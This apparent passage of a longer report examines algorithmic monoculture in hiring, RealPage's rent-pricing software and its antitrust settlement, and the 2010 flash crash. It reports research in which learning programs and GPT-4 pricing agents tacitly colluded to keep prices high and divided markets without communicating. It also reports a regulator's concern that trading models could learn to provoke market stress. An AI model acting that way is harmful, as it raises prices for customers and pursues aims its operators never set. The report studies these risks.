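An invented example shows how. Two firms each hire one person from three candidates, two good and one bad. They share an algorithm that never ranks the bad candidate first but ranks them second 20% of the time. The first firm hires the top candidate and the second firm hires the next one on the list, so the second firm hires the bad candidate 20% of the time. If each firm instead makes its own, less accurate list, it still puts a good candidate first but puts the bad one second 30% of the time. Half the time, the firms have different first choices and both get them. The other half, the second firm has to take its second choice, so it hires the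 bad candidate 15% of the time overall. The two firms do better with the less accurate lists because their first choices often differ.

It is less clear how large this loss could be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on it for one type of hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that firms could avoid much of the damage if they accounted for their rivals' use of the same ranking instead of just following it.

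### Shared rejection in real applications

The best measurements come from pymetrics, a company whose technology is part of Workday's tools, according to Mobley's complaint. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from random people in its database, and the model recommends applicants who play more like the staff. On average, the models did not recommend about 42% of applicants. The study counts these applicants as rejected because employers received some 2,400 applications per position and were unlikely to look at those the model did not recommend.

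Few people were assessed by exactly the same model at two companies. But pymetrics used the same 12 core games for every job and kept each person's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect applications for most of a year.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected by all ten. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, these figures would be roughly 3% and 0.02%. The actual figures were also well above the study's more careful baseline, which used each position's own rejection rate. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure represents about 21 people. The figure for four positions is much more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 people.

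Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani's team concluded that the extra shared rejections might be a distinctive effect of having one supplier.

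The comparison can't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. Kline and his colleagues made their fictitious applicants about equally attractive to employers, but real applicants differ, and most employers will turn down a weak applicant even if they share no software. The pymetrics data include no separate measure of ability, so nobody knows how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the job well.

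The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Everyone passed at least 52, but people don't apply for every job. When the simulation limited applicants to jobs that people with overlapping applications had tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. Sending that many is hard for young people who already face fewer entry-level openings.

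### Race, names and language models

US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to spot possible discrimination. They look more closely if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all its jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5% of positions failed. Pooling the jobs hid these failures because strong results in some offset weak results in others. The games didn't ask for applicants' names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Failing the test doesn't prove illegal discrimination, since an employer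 may be able to justify the practice.

Language models can read a whole résumé, including the name. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai had several models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women slightly higher than men with similar records, and scored Black men lower. They estimated that this could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Newer models may behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested more than a dozen, using 24,024 pairs of résumés per model to compare Black and white applicants and twice as many to compare men and women. Samples that large can detect very small biases. If a model gave different answers to the two résumés in 4% of the Black and white pairs, a gap between the groups of about a quarter of a percentage point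 would be distinguishable from chance.

A small bias in one recruiter affects one employer's applicants. If a model used by many employers screened a million people from one group, and bias lowered their interview rate by 2 percentage points, 20,000 of them would miss an interview, and the same people might be rejected again at the next company.

Having a person make the final choice may not reduce bias much. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with or without help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With an AI that favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time.

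### The case for a single system

The alternative to a shared algorithm is usually many recruiters, and they discriminate too. In Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment, applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back from employers than those with distinctively white names. Some of those employers probably used screening software, so the gap doesn't measure human prejudice alone, but similar experiments found discrimination long before such software was common.

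Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 theory, has since argued that people worry too much about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one is fixed too, because when every firm rejects the same person, somebody else gets the job. If two firms each hire one of three candidates and the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

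This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment. It also changes what the 20% in the earlier example means, since that figure counts people who never get past screening and doesn't show that fewer people find work. But if the same people are rejected every time, they will be out of work for longer, which can damage their health and make the next employer less willing to hire them. In the terms used for the translation agency, this is a distributional harm that doesn't show up in total employment.

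Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm could make discrimination easier to find and remove. The pymetrics study partly supports this argument. Nobody could ask hundreds of recruiters to reassess the same 939 people under identical conditions. One correction to a shared model would also reach every employer that uses it.

The Workday case shows how hard this can be. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. She also ruled that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant records and so didn't have to hand them over. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. Bommasani's team had access only because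 pymetrics agreed to it.

### What an audit would have to measure

An audit would first need to track anonymized applicants across employers and check each position separately for differences by race, sex, age and disability. New York City's guidance on hiring audits appears to let suppliers merge data from many employers, which could hide the problem the pymetrics study found.

The audit would also need to establish which rejections were wrong. Employers could interview a random sample of the people the software rejected, without telling the interviewers which applicants these were, and hire some of those who did well. Their later performance would show how often the software turns away good workers, and whether it keeps turning away the same ones. The audit should also have human recruiters screen the same applicants for comparison, because recruiters' errors aren't fully independent either,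 since many recruiters share the same prejudices.

Even with all this information, people could disagree about which system is better. Suppose the audit found that recruiters wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants, with independent errors, while the shared software wrongly rejects 20%, the same people at every employer. A qualified applicant to ten employers would pass an average of seven screens with the recruiters and eight with the software. But the chance of being wrongly rejected by all ten would be about six in a million with the recruiters and one in five with the software. Employers would have good reason to prefer the software, and so would most applicants, though not the fifth it wrongly rejected.

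## Software that sets prices: RealPage and learning algorithms

When sellers share a pricing system, it may work very well for them at their customers' expense. The main example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents for apartment buildings. By its own estimate, RealPage had at least 80% of the US market for such software. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025.

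### How the software recommended a rent

Most of what the public knows about the software comes from the government's amended complaint, which the Department of Justice reprinted in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint's claims are allegations, and RealPage later settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Two of RealPage's programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), collected private records from competing landlords every night. The records covered the rent each tenant had agreed to pay after discounts, the length of the lease, and how many people had visited or applied. Landlords used the two programs in buildings with about 3 million apartments. RealPage also drew on its other products, such as its property-management software, which gave it records on more than 16 million apartments, including many whose landlords set rents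 by hand. Its staff made over 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords for more data. A rival who looked at public listings would see only asking rents, and nothing about what tenants paid to renew.

The software turned these records into a rent roughly as follows:

1. Train a model on millions of past leases and applications to predict supply and demand (AIRM only).
2. Choose a set of similar buildings nearby, and use their signed leases to work out the lowest and highest rents in the local market.
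3. Forecast how many apartments the landlord will have to fill and how many people will apply.
4. If leasing is off target, or competitors' rents have moved, estimate how renters would respond to different rents and recommend a new one for each type of apartment.
5. Adjust the rent of each individual apartment for features such as a view, and for how many other leases will end at the same time, which could include competitors' leases.

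Each morning a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's or set a different one. Managers could accept many recommendations at once but had to justify every refusal in writing. A RealPage adviser who disagreed with a refusal could raise it with the manager's boss. Landlords could also switch on "auto-accept", which let the software change rents without a manager's approval, by default by up to 3% a day and 8% a week.

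RealPage told reporters that customers accepted its recommendations less than half the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. The complaint gives a consistent rate of 40–50% between 2017 and mid-2023, but it counts a recommendation as accepted only if the final rent was within 1% of it. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

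Neither side's figure is a good measure of influence. A manager who ignored the software and left the rent alone would count as accepting whenever the recommended change was under 1%. A manager who wanted to cut the rent by 6% and settled for 2% after an argument with the adviser might count as refusing. The 5% band is also wide. On a rent of $1,800, it allows a difference of $90 a month in either direction, more than the average overcharge economists have estimated.

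### How rents could rise without a conversation

An invented example shows why landlords benefit from raising rents together. Suppose two similar buildings each have 20 empty apartments, and each landlord must choose between asking $1,500 and $1,650 a month.

| Rents | What each landlord collects per month |
|---|---|
| Both ask $1,500 | 20 × $1,500 = $30,000 |
| One asks $1,650, the other $1,500 | The dearer building fills only 15 and collects $24,750, while the cheaper one collects $30,000 |
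| Both ask $1,650 | 19 × $1,650 = $31,350 |

Both landlords prefer the last row, but the first to raise the rent alone would lose $5,250 a month. If they can't see each other's leases, they may well stay at $1,500. Software that recommends $1,650 to both removes most of the risk of raising the rent alone, without the landlords having to contact each other. Nineteen tenants in each building then pay $150 more, and one apartment in each stays empty.

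The complaint describes a similar effect on a larger scale. When some landlords raised rents as the software recommended, the market range rose, and the software then recommended increases to their neighbours. A RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the product, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

RealPage had also added rules, which it called guardrails, that mostly worked in one direction. The settlement restricts each of them:

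| Feature | What it allegedly did | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Price floor | Never recommended less than the lowest local rent, but could exceed the highest | Equal room below the floor and above the ceiling, with the percentage set by the landlord |
| Revenue protection | When demand was weak, aimed to fill fewer apartments instead of cutting rents enough to fill them | No artificial cut in the target number of leases |
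| Sold-out mode | Once a landlord had met its target, recommended the highest rent that competitors charged | No use of competitors' data |
| The "governor" | Passed on most calculated increases but replaced decreases with the recent average rent | Equal limits on increases and decreases, chosen by each landlord |

Some landlords disliked the results. One complained in June 2023 that "something in your model is broken" because it was not cutting rents much despite many vacancies. RealPage replied that the model still predicted higher earnings from leasing fewer apartments at higher rents.

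According to the complaint, the landlords also talked to each other. In September 2020, for example, Camden and Greystar exchanged information on renewal rents, occupancy and discounts. If rents were too high, it is therefore hard to say how much of the excess the software caused.

### The case, the defence and the settlement

The government claimed that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage, and that each had agreed with RealPage to use software they knew would align their rents. It also claimed that RealPage had used its large store of data to monopolise the market for rent-setting software.

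RealPage replied that its data were anonymous and aggregated, that no landlord could see a competitor's rents, and that customers made their own decisions. It has also maintained that its use of data lowered rents and reduced vacancies, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out different terms for training a model and running it. When the software calculates a rent, it may no longer use competitors' private data, with narrow exceptions for buildings with little history and for some old surveys. For training, RealPage may still use private data that are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease. A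 monitor will check compliance for three years, and the settlement lasts seven, though the government can end it after four.

Critics thought the settlement was far too weak. Common Dreams quoted one who called it a "sham settlement" because landlords could still align rents using public data. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could "move forward mostly with business as usual". In May 2026 the government told the court that the deal fully resolved the problem, according to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026). A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the deal, WSOC-TV reported.

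In July 2026, the government proposed stricter terms for Willow Bridge, a RealPage customer that manages over 240,000 apartments. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the settlement would bar Willow Bridge from using any outside pricing product whose algorithm was trained on other landlords' data, however old. On its face, that would rule out even a RealPage product that complied fully with RealPage's own settlement.

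North Carolina is still pursuing its own claims against RealPage, and several states have rejected the company's argument that the federal deal makes their claims pointless, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge in Tennessee has let five more attorneys general seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents, because settlements with tenants already cover those damages (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

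Those tenant settlements total almost $360 million, and the court approved them in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover anyone who rented in a building licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025 (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The defendants deny wrongdoing.

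### What tenants paid

The settlement fund is a poor guide to what tenants lost, because it reflects both sides' guesses about how a trial would end as well as any overcharge. Before lawyers' fees, it comes to about $120 for each of the 3 million apartments on the two main programs, for all seven years.

Economists have tried to estimate the overcharge directly. This is difficult because rents could be higher in buildings that use the software even if every landlord acted alone. If a new employer comes to town and demand for housing jumps, a landlord who sets rents by hand may take months to notice, while one with good software raises them the next week. But a landlord who responds faster should also cut rents sooner when demand falls.

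Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim tested both explanations in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, using rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 and their own records of which managers had adopted pricing software. They found good evidence of faster response, since buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts than other buildings in the same market.

They then estimated how readily renters switch between buildings, and used this to predict rents under two assumptions. In one, each landlord maximises its own profit. In the other, landlords with the same software maximise their combined profit, as if they had one owner. The second assumption fitted the actual rents better. It predicted rents about $25 a month higher per apartment than the first, or roughly $1.3 billion a year across some 4.2 million apartments.

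The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate in December 2024. It found that coordination cost tenants in affected apartments an estimated average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The council built on Calder-Wang and Kim's approach but simulated what rents would be without coordination, so it assumed that coordination was happening.

Both estimates depend heavily on how easily renters switch buildings and on landlords' costs, which nobody outside the companies observes. If renters are more attached to their neighbourhoods than the model assumes, a landlord acting alone could charge more, and some of the apparent overcharge would disappear. Calder-Wang and Kim's data also end before 2022, when RealPage changed sold-out mode to go straight to competitors' highest rents. There is good evidence that landlords responded faster, and they probably also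 coordinated, though coordination is much harder to measure.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

RealPage's customers shared a supplier and a pool of data. Economists have also studied pricing programs that share neither and that nobody designed to cooperate. The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello.

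They put two simulated firms in a market where customers prefer the cheaper product but don't all switch for a small difference. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a score for every action in every situation and updates it by trial and error. The programs could choose from 15 prices, and all they remembered was the last price each firm had charged. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations with 15 possible prices in each, or 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updated the score of the price it had just used:

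new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much weight it gives future profits. Suppose the old score is 10, α is 0.1, the profit is 2 and the best score next round is 11. The new score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.95 × 11) = 10.245, so the program becomes slightly more likely to choose that price. The programs often chose prices at random at first, and did so less over time.

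The researchers measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when firms earn what they would under ordinary competition and 1 when they earn as much as a single owner of both firms would. If the competitive profit is 100, the monopoly profit is 150 and the firms actually earn 140, the index is (140 − 100) ÷ (150 − 100) = 0.8. The index doesn't measure how much customers lose. If the monopoly profit were only 102, an index of 0.8 would mean that profits had risen by just 1.6%.

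Calvano and his colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, and the average index was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. High prices might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, which made the first program's cut unprofitable, and over the next several rounds both returned to roughly their original prices. The programs had learned to punish price cuts without being told to, and with no way to communicate except through prices. The average index fell from about 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

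A serious weakness is that the programs took an average of about 850,000 rounds to settle down. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 19 months, in a market that stayed the same throughout. In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the method works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that some apparent collusion arises because programs stop experimenting too early, which would make it closer to a mistake than a strategy. Customers would pay the high price either way, but better software might correct a mistake, while it would probably keep a profitable strategy.

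Real markets offer some evidence too. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In places with two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. If it merely responded better to demand, a station should have gained by adopting it alone. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in pricing, so they may have misclassified some.

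### Language models as price-setters

Language models avoid the long training. They can also follow plain instructions in many different markets, which makes them plausible pricing agents for real firms, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites Anthropic's blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents with its Claude models.

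Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran the first experiments of this kind, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They began by checking which models could find a good price when they had no competitor. OpenAI's GPT-4 could, but several others available at the time could not. They then had two copies of GPT-4 compete in a market like the one Calvano's team had used.

In each round, the model received an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent prices, sales and profits, and its own notes from earlier rounds. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. Each run lasted 300 rounds, or about ten months for a shop that changes its prices daily. The instructions did not mention collusion, and the copies could not exchange messages.

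Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions the researchers tried. One set included a reminder that undercutting a competitor would usually sell more. Without that reminder, prices were higher still and profits came close to the monopoly level. A shop owner could easily write either version without realising that it mattered. The models' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly for fear of a price war, and the researchers' analysis of how the notes affected prices supports this. The notes alone would be weaker evidence, because language models' explanations don't always match what drives their choices.

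A later experiment, described in *Institutional AI* (2026), gave language models several products to sell. The models divided the market by specialising in different products, again without communicating. Customers could find this harder to notice than two shops charging the same high price.

The main criticism of the early experiments, made in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), is that they typically used identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms choose different models, write their own instructions and have different information. Two copies of one model may cooperate partly because they reason alike. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also studies markets in which the sellers use different models. If differences do break up collusion, the risk will depend partly on how many firms rely on the same few AI suppliers. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and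 it isn't clear whether newer models would collude more or less, since a more capable model might be better both at sustaining high prices and at spotting when undercutting would be profitable.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but it doesn't prohibit high prices. Two petrol stations can watch each other's signs and match every increase for years, and US courts will treat this as lawful unless there is evidence that the owners agreed to it. The rule is partly practical, because a court can order the owners to stop conspiring but can't easily order them to ignore each other's prices.

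The Justice Department could apply this law to RealPage because every landlord had a licence contract with the company. The government argued that landlords knew how RealPage would use their data. Such contracts are not always enough. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case brought by guests against Las Vegas hotels that had all used the same pricing software. In that case, the guests had not shown that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information, and the hotels were free to ignore its advice.

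Calvano's programs had no contract with each other, no common supplier and no private data. They used only the last price each firm had charged, which is public in most shops. The RealPage settlement allows software to use that kind of information, so a landlord could comply fully while running a program that had learned to punish competitors' rent cuts.

Two states have changed their laws. New York's, in force since December 2025, prohibits landlords from setting housing rents on the advice of software that collects rents or lease terms from two or more landlords and uses an algorithm to recommend what to charge. It covers public as well as private data, which addresses the critics' main complaint about the federal settlement. RealPage challenged the law in court before it took effect, arguing that it restricts speech.

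California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that uses competitors' data to influence prices. A company may not use one as part of a conspiracy, or coerce another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently. Such facts are difficult to allege before plaintiffs have seen a company's documents.

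Both laws should make another arrangement like RealPage's easier to challenge, but neither clearly covers two firms that each build their own program and share nothing, because both laws depend on the firms having something in common.

The legal economist Joseph Harrington has proposed prohibiting certain kinds of pricing program in such cases, instead of looking for an agreement. A court would ask whether the program rewards a competitor for keeping prices high and punishes it for cutting them. Investigators can test this by feeding the program thousands of invented price cuts and recording how it responds, whereas they can't rerun a manager's decisions. The test would be less conclusive for language models, because rewording one sentence of the instructions can change the prices. The firm would have to preserve the exact instructions and model it had used.

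Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang have proposed an audit that doesn't require access to the code. It estimates a seller's "regret", which is how much more the seller could have earned by changing its own price while everyone else's stayed the same. Suppose two firms each earn 140 a month at high prices, and either could earn 160 for a while by undercutting the other. Each has a regret of 20, and if that persists for months, it suggests something is keeping the firm from competing. At competitive prices, no other price would earn more, so the regret is zero.

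A badly designed program could also have high regret, so the audit would put pressure on incompetent sellers as well as collusive ones. The audit could also miss some of the harm. The two landlords in the earlier example would pass it at $1,650, because either would lose $1,350 a month by going back to $1,500 alone.

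## Many automated traders in one market: the 2010 flash crash and AI-agent experiments

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated traders in the United States caused the prices of hundreds of shares and funds to collapse and recover in little more than half an hour, although nothing comparable had happened to the companies behind them. Some investors sold at absurd prices before the recovery. Programs that learn to keep prices high at least benefit the firms that run them, but hardly anyone can have wanted the crash.

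According to the official account, the 2010 flash crash began in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or a little over $50,000 at the time. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as insurance, because the seller makes money when the index falls, which offsets the loss on the shares.

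### The crash minute by minute

Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees contracts like the E-mini. Their staff released the main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the most detailed academic study. It quotes the official timeline and analyses the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts. The study and the official findings aren't independent, because the regulators based part of their narrative on an early version of the study, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

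| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 p.m. | Prices were already unusually volatile, and buyers were becoming scarce |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sold about 35,000 of them as the price fell faster and faster |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading |
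| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and then began to rise |
| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back to where it had started, and most shares had recovered |

Investors were nervous that day about the European debt crisis, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. Their nervousness helps to explain why buyers were scarce, but it can't explain why prices recovered between 2:45 and 3:08 p.m., since Europe's debts didn't change in that time.

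### How ordinary rules fed the fall

Each minute, the fund group's program tried to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. Traders commonly use rules like this to sell a large holding without swamping the market, on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers.

On 6 May much of the trading came from fast automated traders passing contracts among themselves. A simplified calculation shows what that can do to a seller that follows volume. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands n times within a minute. If the program always sells 9% of the total, trading settles at

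total volume = 10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09n).

Suppose no new buyers arrive who want to keep the contracts. If each contract the program sells changes hands once, total trading is about 11,000 contracts a minute, of which the program sells 990. With five changes of hands it sells about 1,640 a minute, and with ten it sells 9,000. With twelve, the total never settles, because each minute's sales create enough trading to make the program sell more in the next.

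Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts that traded constantly but held very little for long, and called them high-frequency traders. These accounts did about 34% of all E-mini trading on the three days before 6 May, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, on those days or on 6 May itself. The fund group's program sold an average of roughly 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause, so it could have sold that many in about a minute and a half. Slower traders who also bought and sold all day, whom the study calls market makers, never held more than 1,500 contracts between them.

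Once the fast traders had as much as they wanted, they sold too. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped sharply, while the market makers kept theirs until afterwards. The study found no significant change in how the fast traders' buying and selling related to prices, which suggests they had not panicked or switched to emergency settings. As they had all week, they tended to buy in seconds when the price was rising and sell in seconds when it was falling. The E-mini market did not require them to keep buying.

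Other programs spread the fall to the share market. When E-minis became cheaper than the shares they track, arbitrageurs (traders who profit from price gaps between markets) bought E-minis and sold shares or index funds. This normally keeps prices in the two markets close together, and here it spread the selling from E-minis to the share market.

Falling share prices then set off stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. Someone who owns a $40 share might ask to sell if it falls to $36, expecting to get about $36. But the order doesn't guarantee that price, and if the remaining buyers are offering $20, the share may sell for $20. Many of the most extreme trades came from small investors' orders.

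Each of these rules makes sense for its user in a normal market. The fund group wanted insurance, the fast traders wanted to keep their holdings small, the arbitrageurs wanted to profit from a price gap, and the small investors wanted to limit their losses. None of the rules required AI or any knowledge of what the other programs were doing.

### The dispute over what started it

The regulators' report treats the fund group's program as the trigger. Nanex, a company that sells market data, objected that the program never placed orders that traded immediately against waiting buyers. If so, it sold only to buyers who came to it, which makes it harder to blame for pushing the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, found instead that half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept whatever price buyers are offering. They put more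 weight on a breakdown in arbitrage between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund. Without arbitrageurs, a seller of E-minis can't reach the buyers in the share market.

Three other economists, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, measured how likely market makers were to be trading with people who knew more than they did. They found abnormal readings hours before the fund group began to sell at 2:32. Market makers who suspect they are trading with better-informed people have good reason to withdraw.

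In 2015 US authorities accused another trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash. Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in west London, had placed large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made other traders think heavy selling was coming. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016. But by the authorities' own account, he had switched off his program about five minutes before the price reached its lowest point. Kirilenko's team could not have detected his influence, because their data include only completed trades, not cancelled orders.

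The fund group kept selling during the recovery. It sold all 75,000 contracts within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, and it had sold only 35,000 before the pause. It must therefore have sold the other 40,000 in about seven minutes, roughly twice as fast as before, while the price was steady or rising. Heavy selling alone was not enough to cause a crash. The program probably started the steepest part of the fall, but only because so few traders were willing to hold what it sold.

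### Pauses and circuit breakers

The exchange's software triggered the five-second pause automatically when it detected that waiting stop orders were about to push the E-mini price by more than 6 index points, or roughly half a percent, in one cascade. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, which finds one price to match the waiting buy and sell orders. Most people can't do anything in five seconds, but the pause let buy orders accumulate without the selling programs using them up.

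The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as errors, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They cancelled only trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. If one of the two investors in the earlier example had sold at $15, the exchange would have cancelled the trade and returned the share. The other, who sold at $20, would have lost half the share's value, with no remedy. The total value of the market had hardly changed by 3:08, so most of the lasting harm came from money moving from some traders to others.

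In June 2010 the SEC and the exchanges began a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. If an S&P 500 share moved by 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. A second trial, from September, set out when exchanges would cancel trades. In April 2013 a system called limit up–limit down began to replace the first trial. It blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price and halts trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. It also started as a pilot, and the SEC did not make it permanent until 2019. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole share market to a 7% fall from the previous day's close. Falls of that size halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

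Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than a thousand times, which made it hard to value any fund that held the halted shares. A halt gives people, or programs with other rules and information, time to step in, but it doesn't change the programs that were already trading, so it will do less good if everyone reaches the same conclusion during the halt.

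### Official warnings about similar models

Financial regulators have the same worry about AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, published *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. It warned that firms using similar models or data might take similar positions and act the same way in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that it makes more money during market stress and then act to make stress more likely. The model could do this without being told to, just as the pricing programs in Calvano's experiments learned on their own to punish price cuts.

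In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's largest economies, listed correlated trading among the main risks of AI in finance. Its October 2025 follow-up on monitoring these risks found that most authorities were still at an early stage of doing so. A regulator may know that two banks both use AI without knowing whether they use the same model, or whether they use it to trade or only to summarise documents.

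The flash crash gives these warnings only partial support. The programs involved had different owners, purposes and rules, and the crash happened because those rules interacted badly, so having firms use a variety of models would not have prevented it. Similar models could cause a different problem by removing the traders who would otherwise take the other side of a trade.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a small experiment that shows how much acting alike can matter, even when average behaviour stays the same. AI agents were placed in 24 groups of nine, and each agent could request option A, request option B or wait. A group could finish all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In one version, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions. In another, each agent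 in a group saw a different number, but the full set of instructions across all the groups was the same in both versions.

One model's agents chose A about as often when they saw different numbers (158 times out of 216) as when they saw the same number (160 times). But the different numbers led agents in the same group to split their choices, and nine of the 24 groups then finished every job. In a market, a similar split would leave some traders who could still buy when three-quarters of them sell, whereas if all of them sell in three-quarters of the markets, those markets have no buyers. The experiment was a puzzle about dividing work, so regulators can't use it to estimate how likely traders on a real exchange are to all sell at once.

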